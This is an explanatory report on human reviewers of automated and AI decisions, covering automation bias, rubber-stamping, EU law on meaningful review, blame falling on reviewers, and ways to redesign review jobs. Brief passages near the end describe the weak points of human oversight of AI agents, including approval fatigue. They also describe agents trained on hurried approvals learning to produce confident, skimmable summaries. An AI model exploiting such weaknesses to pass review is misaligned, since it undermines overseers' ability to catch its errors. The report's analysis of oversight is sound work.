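Other people defer to AI even though they face no penalty for disagreeing. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8, so the given grade was too harsh, and others saw one that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI.

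When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. Adjusting for factors such as the teacher's subject and county widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average. When the grade was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference.

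Both groups left much of the original mistake in place, so most of the under-correction had little to do with AI. Teachers may have treated any existing grade as a starting point, or wanted to avoid contradicting whoever gave it.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI was. This explanation is shaky because they asked for these opinions only after the teachers had chosen a grade, so some teachers may have been justifying their choice. The explanation is also inconsistent with their other results, because they say the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability but report elsewhere that teachers rated colleagues as more able in both scenarios.

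The experiment did not vary the teachers' accountability, and no real student received the grade. It therefore supports automation bias or misplaced trust, rather than defensive approval, as a reason for approving errors. It also shows that reviewers can fail to correct an output even when they have the authority to change it and an almost complete answer key.

### Telling the explanations apart

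Defensive approval, automation bias, overload and justified trust can all lead a reviewer to approve nearly everything. They differ in what she believes when the system is wrong, and in what would help her catch more errors.

| Explanation | What she believes about a wrong output | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive approval | She suspects that it is wrong | Removing the extra risk of overriding |
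| Automation bias | She accepts it although she could see contrary evidence | Getting her to weigh that evidence herself |
| Overload | She has had no time to form a view | More time for each file |
| Justified trust | She rarely meets one | Little, because there are few errors to catch |

Suppose the caseworker overrides the system in two or three of her 120 files. If the system made six errors in those 120 files, she missed at least half of them, even if every override was right. If it made only one, she may have caught it. To test whether her trust in the system is justified, an employer can recheck a sample of her cases, or plant files with known mistakes and count how many she finds.

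Researchers could look for defensive approval by asking a reviewer how likely each decision is to be wrong and promising that her answer will affect neither her nor the case. If she privately doubts decisions that she officially approves, she is approving them for some reason other than trust. This method would not detect a reviewer who had stopped looking for errors because overriding decisions was too risky.

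An experiment could go further by changing one condition at a time. It could keep the written justification for overrides but assure some caseworkers, chosen at random, that managers will not use their overrides against them. Others could get more time for each file and no assurance. Abolishing the written justification would be a poor test, because writing it takes twelve minutes and also exposes the caseworker to blame. If she then overrode more often, the reason could be either less fear or more time.

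To test for automation bias, researchers could have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation, then compare it with their final answer. Physicians in the heart-sound trial gave up correct first answers when a failing AI disagreed, even though the trial didn't penalize them for disagreeing with it. This looks more like self-doubt than self-protection, but a hospital that saw only their final answers could not have told which it was.

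Several explanations may apply to the same reviewer. Stone, Jessup and colleagues (2022, in a Taylor & Francis journal) expect automation bias mostly when people are trying to save mental effort under a heavy workload or in complex, urgent situations. If they are right, giving reviewers more time could reduce both overload and automation bias. It would help less when a reviewer already knows the output is wrong but is afraid to say so.

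### Does exhaustion lead to rubber-stamping?

Exhaustion is a plausible cause of approval by default, but no study seems to have tested this directly among people who review automated decisions. Goulas and colleagues note that fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI's grade or judge more independently. Tate and Yang reported that overwhelmed experts sometimes "let it go", but they did not measure how tired the experts were or how many errors they missed.

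In the override model, exhaustion could matter in two ways. A tired reviewer may notice fewer warning signs, so p, their estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, stays close to the system's average error rate. Overriding may also feel like more effort, which raises c. With equal blame of 10 for each mistake, raising c from 0 to 6 moves the threshold for overriding from p = 0.50 to p = 0.80.

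Burnout could have a stronger effect than ordinary tiredness because it also involves mental distance from the job. A detached caseworker may no longer care much about either kind of blame. If F and O both fall to 1 while the effort of overriding stays at 2, the threshold rises to 1.5. No probability can be that high, so she would approve even a decision she knew was wrong. In the model, this happens whenever the effort of overriding is greater than the blame for approving an error. Her approvals would look defensive even though she was no longer trying to avoid blame.

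Exhaustion could also have the opposite effect on an anxious reviewer. If she dreads being the person who missed something, F rises, and she may start to override on weak evidence. If a survey found no overall relationship between exhaustion and approval rates, the opposite effects in these two groups might be cancelling out.

Rubber-stamping could in turn affect exhaustion, since a reviewer who approves everything spends less effort than a colleague who reads each file. The drone overseers with only one available action found their task less taxing than those with four or six did, but also less meaningful over time. Approving by default might likewise leave a reviewer less exhausted but more detached.

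Researchers could plant known errors at random points in a shift to see whether reviewers miss more of them as they tire. To study burnout, they would have to follow the same reviewers for months and see whether exhaustion or detachment rises before their detection rate falls.

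## What does the law ask of reviewers, and does it protect them?

Rubber-stamping can put an employer in breach of the law. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions about people, and an organisation cannot avoid the restriction just by having someone sign off on them. The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do, but the rules most relevant to reviewers do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Both laws impose duties on organisations, and neither protects a reviewer from blame for something she could not control.

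### Meaningful review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

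Stopping a benefit has legal effects, so the ban would cover the caseworker's files if her signature did not count as human involvement. Under guidance from European data protection regulators, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's output without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The caseworker has formal authority, but she may well be unable to consider everything relevant in four minutes. The guidance gives no minimum time or expected number of overrides, so a regulator would have to judge the arrangement as a whole.

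Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions that a person has meaningfully reviewed, so employers have a reason to describe their reviewers as competent, well informed and free to disagree. After a serious mistake, an investigator could use the same description to argue that the reviewer was in control. If a court found that her review was only a formality, she would have good evidence that she was not in control. But that ruling would be about the organisation's breach and would not settle whether she was liable.

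### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU's 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the question, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation.

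The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The American bankers who had to defend automated refusals they did not understand were in a similar position. The judgment makes SCHUFA answerable for its score and so moves part of the duty to explain towards the people who have the information, whereas a moral crumple zone moves blame towards people who have little control.

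The judgment's implications for the caseworker are less clear. SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, whereas her office both runs the software and makes the decision. She follows the system's recommendation in about 98% of cases, which looks like strong reliance, but careful checking could produce the same rate if the system were nearly always right. The judgment also does not address what happens to a bank employee who passes on a bad score.

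Regulators and courts have since acted on it against the companies that produce the scores. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. In March 2025 a regional court in Bamberg, Germany, ruled against SCHUFA, accepting that a score could be a clearly determining factor in a decision without being the only reason for it, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

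The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### What a reviewer must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, lending, policing and public benefits. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

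- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

These abilities cover much of the information and causal power that effective oversight needs, though the Act requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate". The list does not mention time or prohibit penalties for using the override. A benefits system with an override button would seem to meet the fourth requirement even if each override meant twelve minutes of paperwork for the caseworker.

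The employer's duties fill part of this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker could argue that four minutes per file does not give her the necessary support, or that she lacks real authority if an override puts her behind quota. Her employer could reply that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its resources. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, which may help settle such disputes.

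In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) argues that the oversight requirements in the two articles bind both developers and deployers, although some read Article 14 as applying to developers alone. Binding only one of them would defeat the purpose, because a developer can supply a good override function and an employer can then discourage people from using it.

Deployers must also monitor how a high-risk system performs and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The hospital therefore has the duty to monitor for failures that a reviewer cannot see from single cases, like the AI's decline in the heart-sound trial.

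The record-keeping rule helps reviewers less. Deployers need to keep a system's automatic logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. An auditor who opens the file after a year may find the caseworker's signature but no record of what the system did.

For one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match could do some of the worst harm in those settings.

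AI agents fit the rules less easily. Baum and colleagues point out that the ideas behind Article 14 come from systems with identifiable moments when a person can step in. They think setting limits in advance, as they propose, arguably satisfies the article. If regulators accept that reading, the person who writes the limits will have much more control than an employee who only receives the agent's alerts.

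### What applies in December 2026

Providers and deployers were due to start meeting the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. Days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers uses including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review.

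| Rule | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Providers and deployers | Applies, in a weaker form |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, stand-alone systems | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

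High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and public authorities must ensure that systems intended for the public sector comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits office installs its software before December 2027 and leaves its design unchanged, it might therefore not owe its caseworkers the protections in Article 26 until August 2030.

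Only one of these AI Act duties is already in force, and it is weak. Employers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI, but under the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any particular level. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice enforcement can start once each country has set up its authority.

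### The reviewer's own exposure

The AI Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes a definition that includes individuals who act professionally, so a doctor with her own practice could be both the deployer and the reviewer. An employed caseworker is unlikely to be a deployer, because she uses the system under her office's authority. She should not be fined under the Act, but the Act does not stop anyone from pursuing her under other laws.

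A reviewer's employer can discipline her under her contract and national employment law. A radiologist can also lose her licence if a professional regulator finds her careless. In many countries employers must pay for harm their staff negligently cause at work, so injured people usually sue the employer. The employee sometimes remains liable too. Prosecutors can charge an individual without charging the company, as they did after the Uber crash.

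Ordinary law takes some account of control. A negligence claim generally depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, so a reviewer who had no sign of an error may have a good defence. Serious criminal charges usually require personal fault. But these defences depend on showing what the reviewer could and could not see, and she may still have to go through a long investigation first and may lose her job.

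Once Article 26 applies, an employer's failure to provide training or authority could support such a defence. The information required by Article 14 could help too, as suggested by the mock jurors who judged a radiologist more leniently after learning the AI's error rate. But that information could also hurt a reviewer's case. If she misses an error after being trained on automation bias, she may look more careless because her employer can say it warned her. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly expects that, if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely a person followed the provider's instructions.

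The AI Act offers one form of personal protection by extending the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it. A caseworker who reported that her office had given her no real authority could be protected from retaliation. But the rules don't protect her from the consequences of having approved a wrong decision, and before December 2027 her office has few oversight duties under the Act that it could breach.

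### Why the law puts a human there

Legislators often require human review without deciding what the human is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles, and one person may have several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt general rules to a particular case |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency |
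| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision more acceptable |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help people to use or deal with the system |

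The accountability role is the closest to a moral crumple zone. It can be legitimate when the person has enough control to deserve the liability, as a surgeon usually does. It is a problem when an employer tells a reviewer that her role is corrective but organises the job so that she can only absorb liability. She can then be blamed for errors without having the information and time she would need to correct them.

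The roles can also conflict. If the caseworker is there to provide friction, her slowness is useful, but an employer who wants her to process 120 files a day will treat it as a fault. An office that values her mainly as an interface will want her to be good with claimants, but that skill does little to help her find mistakes in the software.

Policymakers often make the mistake of expecting a human and a machine together to combine the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The heart-sound trial showed that a machine's bad advice can make the human's decisions worse. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of just adding a person. Article 26 goes some way towards this by requiring support as well as a reviewer, but it leaves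 the reviewer's workload almost entirely up to the employer.

### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful.

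He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore give governments false reassurance, he argues, and an agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. When the algorithm causes harm, vendors and senior managers can shift responsibility to that official, who had little say in whether to buy or use it.

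The evidence for the first step is fairly strong, although it depends on the task. The bail judges who overrode an algorithm badly and the Greek teachers who under-corrected grades support it, but the tennis umpires show that people with good information can do better. Green has shown that legislators should not assume oversight works, but not that it can never work.

His claim about shifting responsibility also fits the blame experiments, in which observers blamed a machine or its maker less when a human had failed alongside it. It is harder to show that oversight policies cause governments to adopt bad algorithms, because governments also adopt them without the reassurance of human oversight. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, compared welfare payments with annual tax records and automatically generated debts, many of them wrong. Constantino describes how the government relied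 on the system without any human check of its accuracy, and claimants had to prove they did not owe the money. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, makes a similar criticism of Article 14, arguing that as a system becomes more accurate, its users trust it more and become less likely to notice when it fails. Article 14 does name automation bias, contrary to the post's claim that it doesn't acknowledge such problems. But it only requires that reviewers can remain aware of the bias, which may not be enough to overcome it.

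Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The benefits office, for example, could test whether caseworkers catch errors planted in a trial batch of files. A poor result would count against the office's plan before any caseworker was blamed for a mistake.

### What mandates can still achieve

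Without a legal duty, an employer can give a reviewer a title and a quota but no training, power or support. Article 26 will let an authority ask what training and support she had and whether she could reverse a decision. If these were inadequate, the employer is in breach even if every file she signed was correct. Fines for deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits office may have less to fear than a bank.

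Enforcement after the SCHUFA judgment shows that such duties can have consequences for companies. They are less certain to help reviewers, who would depend on an authority to act and would have to prove that an override available on paper was too burdensome to use. Authorities will also need a sensible way to judge whether oversight works. Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a better test than whether someone has a training certificate.

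A mandate is therefore compatible with much of Green's criticism. The risk of shifting blame is greatest when a rule requires only a human signature. It is smaller if the employer must also show that the signer could detect and correct errors. The EU has written some of that second requirement into law, but has postponed it and has not addressed time for review.

### A law that moves liability away from the human

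Britain has gone further for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits where she could drive while an authorised self-driving feature controls the car. She is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives during that time. If the car runs a red light, responsibility falls on the company behind the feature, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. Regulators can fine that company or suspend its authorisation.

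The immunity has limits. The car can issue a "transition demand", a signal to take over within a set period, and the user becomes responsible for the driving once that period ends. She must therefore stay fit to drive. She also keeps duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as having insurance. The immunity covers only criminal liability, but under a separate law from 2018, the insurer must usually compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself.

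The handover rules tie the driver's responsibility to what she can realistically do. The handover period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control, and the car must be able to cope safely if she fails to respond. Robyn, the driver in the Delft experiment whose car required her to take over immediately, had neither protection.

The immunity would not have covered the drivers in the Uber and Tesla cases, because their job was to watch the road. It applies only to features that the government has authorised as safe without human monitoring. Drivers who supervise a less capable system remain responsible, even though research shows that people do this badly. But the Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could confuse people into thinking the car drives itself.

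Drivers do not yet have the immunity because much of the Act, which became law in May 2024, depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and kept its target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

A benefits office could not simply copy this arrangement. The user-in-charge is immune because she does not have to monitor the car, whereas checking decisions is the caseworker's whole job. If the caseworker were immune for every error she approved, she would have one less reason to look for errors. A closer equivalent would make her responsible only for files on which she had the relevant information and enough time to use it. The office or its supplier would be responsible for the rest, so claimants would still have someone to hold accountable.

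## What changes to review jobs would bring accountability and control into line?

Employers can match reviewers' accountability to their control without waiting for legislation. They can give reviewers more control or hold them accountable for less. There are good arguments for both options, but few tests of either in real review jobs. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments.

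### Control enables, accountability motivates

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, set out a theory of "control–accountability alignment" among people who develop and use AI. Control enables people to achieve good outcomes and avoid bad ones, and accountability motivates them to use that control in the interests of others as well as their own. People need both to reduce the risks of an AI system, which Grote and her co-authors say include stress among workers.

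The caseworker is accountable but has little control. Her manager may have control without accountability, if he sets the quota and never has to explain the mistakes that follow from it. Grote and colleagues point out that these two misalignments can be linked, because a person in control can pass accountability to someone without control. Fixing only the caseworker's job would still leave the manager with no reason to set a better quota.

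In this theory, who should answer for outcomes depends largely on how complex the system is and whether it keeps learning.

| System | Who can control outcomes | Who should answer for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough to explain | Users, if they make the final decision | Users, once they have the means of control |
| Complex, but fixed after training | Developers in part, users in part at best | Developers |
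| Complex, and still learning in use | Developers in part, through testing and monitoring | Developers, or their senior managers if developers lack control |

The means of control include explanations, time, and the freedom to override the software without being sanctioned. The benefits office has not provided these, so the theory implies that the caseworker should not yet be held accountable for outcomes, even if the software is simple.

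Grote and colleagues don't think anyone can settle this division permanently, because a system that learns from new data changes as people use it. Developers depend on users for data and error reports, and users depend on developers for explanations. The two groups should therefore negotiate from the time they define the problem for as long as the system is in use. In one example, researchers building a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool with a public health agency chose a model that everyone involved could understand over slightly more accurate but far more complex ones.

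Unequal bargaining power is a serious difficulty. Grote and colleagues acknowledge abundant evidence that powerful parties get better results from negotiations, but they hope that a shared norm of accountability will restrain them. A caseworker cannot negotiate with a software supplier, and the supplier may gain if she takes the blame. Grote and colleagues leave the theory's six propositions for future research to test. The closest support for what the theory says about strain is Hall's finding that autonomy reduced the harm from accountability.

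### More control for the caseworker

The most obvious change is to give her more time, but it is also the most expensive. Halving her quota to 60 files would allow eight minutes for each, but the office would need twice as many caseworkers. Sorting the files would cost less. Suppose again that the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and that a document is missing in 60% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the correct ones. About five of her 120 files would then have a missing document, and nearly four of those five decisions would be wrong. If the software marked these files, she could spend 20 minutes on each and still have 3.3 minutes for every other file. She would probably miss most of the two or three errors in files with no missing document.

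She also needs to see the reasons for a decision. If her screen showed the income figure and the rule that led to a refusal, she could compare the figure with the claimant's payslip.

Grote and colleagues want organisations to ensure that users face no sanctions for overriding a system. A promise of no sanctions would not be enough in the benefits office, because each override takes twelve minutes. If the caseworker overrides three decisions in a day, the office should take nine files off her quota to make up for the 36 minutes. It could also ask her to justify a random sample of her approvals, so that overrides would no longer be the only decisions she has to explain. In the override model, both changes would make her willing to override at a lower probability of error.

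The power to halt the system matters when one fault affects many files. Suppose an update makes 1% of decisions wrong in the same way. One caseworker would see about one such file a day and might think it was an isolated mistake, but an office with 20 caseworkers would see about 24 a day. The office could pool their reports and let any caseworker who finds several matching cases suspend that type of decision. False alarms would create a lot of unnecessary work, because staff would have to process those claims by hand during the investigation.

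The prediction that these changes would reduce the reviewer's strain rests on research in other jobs, such as Karasek's interviews with Swedish men, who were not randomly assigned to their working conditions.

### Accountability for the quality of checking

The office could also make her answerable only for carrying out and recording certain checks, and accept liability for the outcome. Grote and colleagues treat visibility, responsibility and liability as separate kinds of accountability, which can fall on different people.

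*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves freezes on customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day, she would have 96 seconds for each proposal. Under data protection law, the organisation is responsible for the frozen accounts, and her approvals are evidence that it designed the oversight badly. This responsibility would help the customers, but it would not necessarily stop the organisation from disciplining her.

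To hold the caseworker accountable for her checking, the office must be able to measure it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time and mental load, instead of just noting that an approval button exists. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. If it led to dismissal, the test would only give the employer another way to blame her.

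Such a test would be unfair to individuals if it relied on only a few planted errors. If she caught eight of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. If she caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%, but at one planted file a day, reaching 100 would take her about five months. Twenty caseworkers together would reach 100 in a week. The office could therefore find out whether the job allows people to catch errors long before it could fairly rank the people doing it.

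Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data in performance evaluations. Reviewers may learn to score well without doing the job better. For instance, a caseworker might start to recognise the planted files and check the rest less carefully.

### Experts who checked an AI's grading

A reviewer can be given more formal control and still be unsure what her job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with a total of twelve computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

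Most participants started regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would willingly have finished the task in their free time. On reflection, participants thought it better to concentrate on extreme marks or on students just below the pass mark. One participant who tried to save students from failing unfairly had a better experience than others in the group. Another looked for undeserved full marks and felt bad about taking points away.

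The participants then designed their ideal screens on paper. The researchers matched the results to the SMART model of work design, which Sharon Parker, one of Grote's co-authors, developed with a colleague. SMART stands for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable, the five qualities of good work in the model. Mastery here means that people understand their task and can tell how well they are doing it. The five qualities gave designers twelve things to consider, which could also apply to the benefits office.

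| Quality | What designers should consider | What it could mean for the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A mix of claims, with borderline ones easy to find |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | Error rates by type of claim, and news of what her overrides achieved |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of methods | Freedom to set a file aside or check it more closely |
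| Relational | Contact with other overseers; connection with people affected; relationship to the AI | Time to discuss odd cases with colleagues |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; a clear division of tasks with the AI | A quota that allows for overrides |

These aims can conflict. Too much freedom can overload people, and a stronger connection with those affected can make responsibilities feel heavier. Some participants removed the button for accepting each grade, and some did not want to correct grades directly, because they feared they would end up grading everything again. In one design, they could only have the AI reassess an answer. That may make the role clearer, but a caseworker who could only have the system reassess a case would have less authority than she has now.

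The participants were between 20 and 32 years old, had little experience with automated grading and did the task only briefly. Nobody tested whether their designs improved detection or well-being, although the later study of eight tutors tried some interface changes in a real course.

### People who oversee AI agents

A grader can at least reread an answer, but an AI agent may take many steps faster than anyone can follow, and the person overseeing it is often also using it to get a task done. People who must keep approving its requests tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight also erodes the skills it requires, because people who rarely do a task themselves become worse at judging it.

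Many of the proposed changes would save reviewers' attention for decisions that need it. Developers could define what an agent may do without approval, check routine properties automatically and group related actions for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also share long or high-stakes tasks between several people.

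Under other proposals, nobody would oversee an agent if they benefit when its output is approved, and employers would drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. In the benefits office, both rules would be reasons not to set a quota of 120 files or pay a bonus for clearing the queue.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to slow reviewers down at important moments, for example by asking what evidence would change their minds. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, although this did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. The AI's explanations may not help either, since they can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, so the caseworker would need the claimant's documents as well as the system's explanation.

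If developers treat approvals as signs of success when they retrain the agent, a tired reviewer's approvals may teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this risk but have not measured it. Their article is a position paper, and they did not test their proposals together.

### Making it safe to report mistakes

A reviewer who discovers that she approved a wrong decision can help correct it only if she dares to mention it. Aviation has long faced this problem. In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

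Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. The new law made it illegal not to report, but it also barred the authority from disclosing reports and protected people from prosecution based on what they reported. Denmark described the results in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. The new duty to report may explain much of the rise, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence that exposure discourages people from reporting.

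Even a trial without punishment may discourage reporting. After an airliner abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because another plane was on the runway, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reporting then fell by half, according to Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic (Moxon, FlightGlobal).

The American system offers limited protection. NASA had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023. Under the rules in its *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime or an accident, and must not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no official finding of a violation in the previous five years. The regulator can still find that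 a violation took place, so the pilot remains accountable in a milder form.

A benefits office could similarly promise not to discipline caseworkers who quickly report their own wrong approvals, unless they signed without opening the file. Claimants would get their money back sooner, and the office would learn where its software fails.

But protection from punishment may not be enough to produce useful reports. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) followed an unnamed safety-critical organisation with 400 front-line operators for two years. At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who usually told them to be more careful. Many confessed quickly because this prevented further questions. One admitted that he had not told the truth and that his manager had encouraged this.

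The organisation then let operators report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators. They filed more reports, and in more detail. In interviews, operators said they were more willing to report mainly because they could make a difference, and less because they no longer feared punishment. The evidence comes from one organisation, with no comparison group, but it suggests that influence over the system makes accountability more productive. Caseworkers may likewise stop reporting faults if nobody fixes them.

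In medicine, the evidence on staff distress is stronger than the evidence on safety. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of health workers involved in such incidents. Non-punitive and supportive responses were generally associated with less distress and fewer harmful effects on people's careers. Most studies surveyed staff only once, so distress may have made people see their employers as harsher. None of the studies tracked over time whether a better response led to more incident reports.

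An organization can also adopt a policy against blame without changing much in practice. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 American hospitals about "just culture", which means looking for faults in the system instead of blaming individuals. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), 211 of them had adopted it. Yet hospitals reported no improvement in how they responded to errors, and adoption was not associated with their quality ratings.

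### Could less accountability reduce care?

A caseworker who is accountable for nothing might stop reading the files. She could also become more prone to automation bias, which Skitka's team found was lower among students who were held accountable.

This is a good argument against blanket immunity but a weaker one against narrower accountability. The Danish law protected people who reported and punished failure to report, and the American rules exclude deliberate violations from protection. The caseworker could likewise remain accountable for skipped checks, concealed mistakes and planted errors that she had the time and information to catch. The main danger is that she would complete every required check mechanically, so the office would still have to examine whether the checks find errors.

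### Could more control make decisions worse?

Control helps claimants only if reviewers use it well. Grote and colleagues cite a study of restaurant inspectors who preferred their own rules of thumb to an AI's more accurate recommendations about where to inspect. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm also did worse than it would have.

A reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects more wrong decisions than she creates. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, this requires:

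0.05 × share of errors corrected > 0.95 × share of correct decisions reversed

Suppose the caseworker corrects three of the six errors in her 120 files. If she also reverses four of the 114 correct decisions, the office makes seven mistakes instead of six. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who catches half of the errors adds more mistakes than she removes if she reverses more than 2.6% of the correct decisions. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, that limit drops to about 0.5%.

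The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An office that considers wrongly stopping a payment much worse than wrongly continuing one should accept that reviewers will reverse more correct refusals. It should also give reviewers better information before encouraging them to override more. A colleague could check doubtful overrides, as long as this did not become a new penalty for disagreeing.

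### When to abolish a review post

Some review posts may not be worth repairing. If caseworkers miss nearly all the planted errors even with the best information and the most time the office can give them, their signatures may protect the office but nobody else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* places the remedy earlier, at the point where the bad information that led to the frozen accounts entered the agent's reasoning. An office could similarly correct a faulty data source or restrict the software to the kinds of claim it has been tested on.

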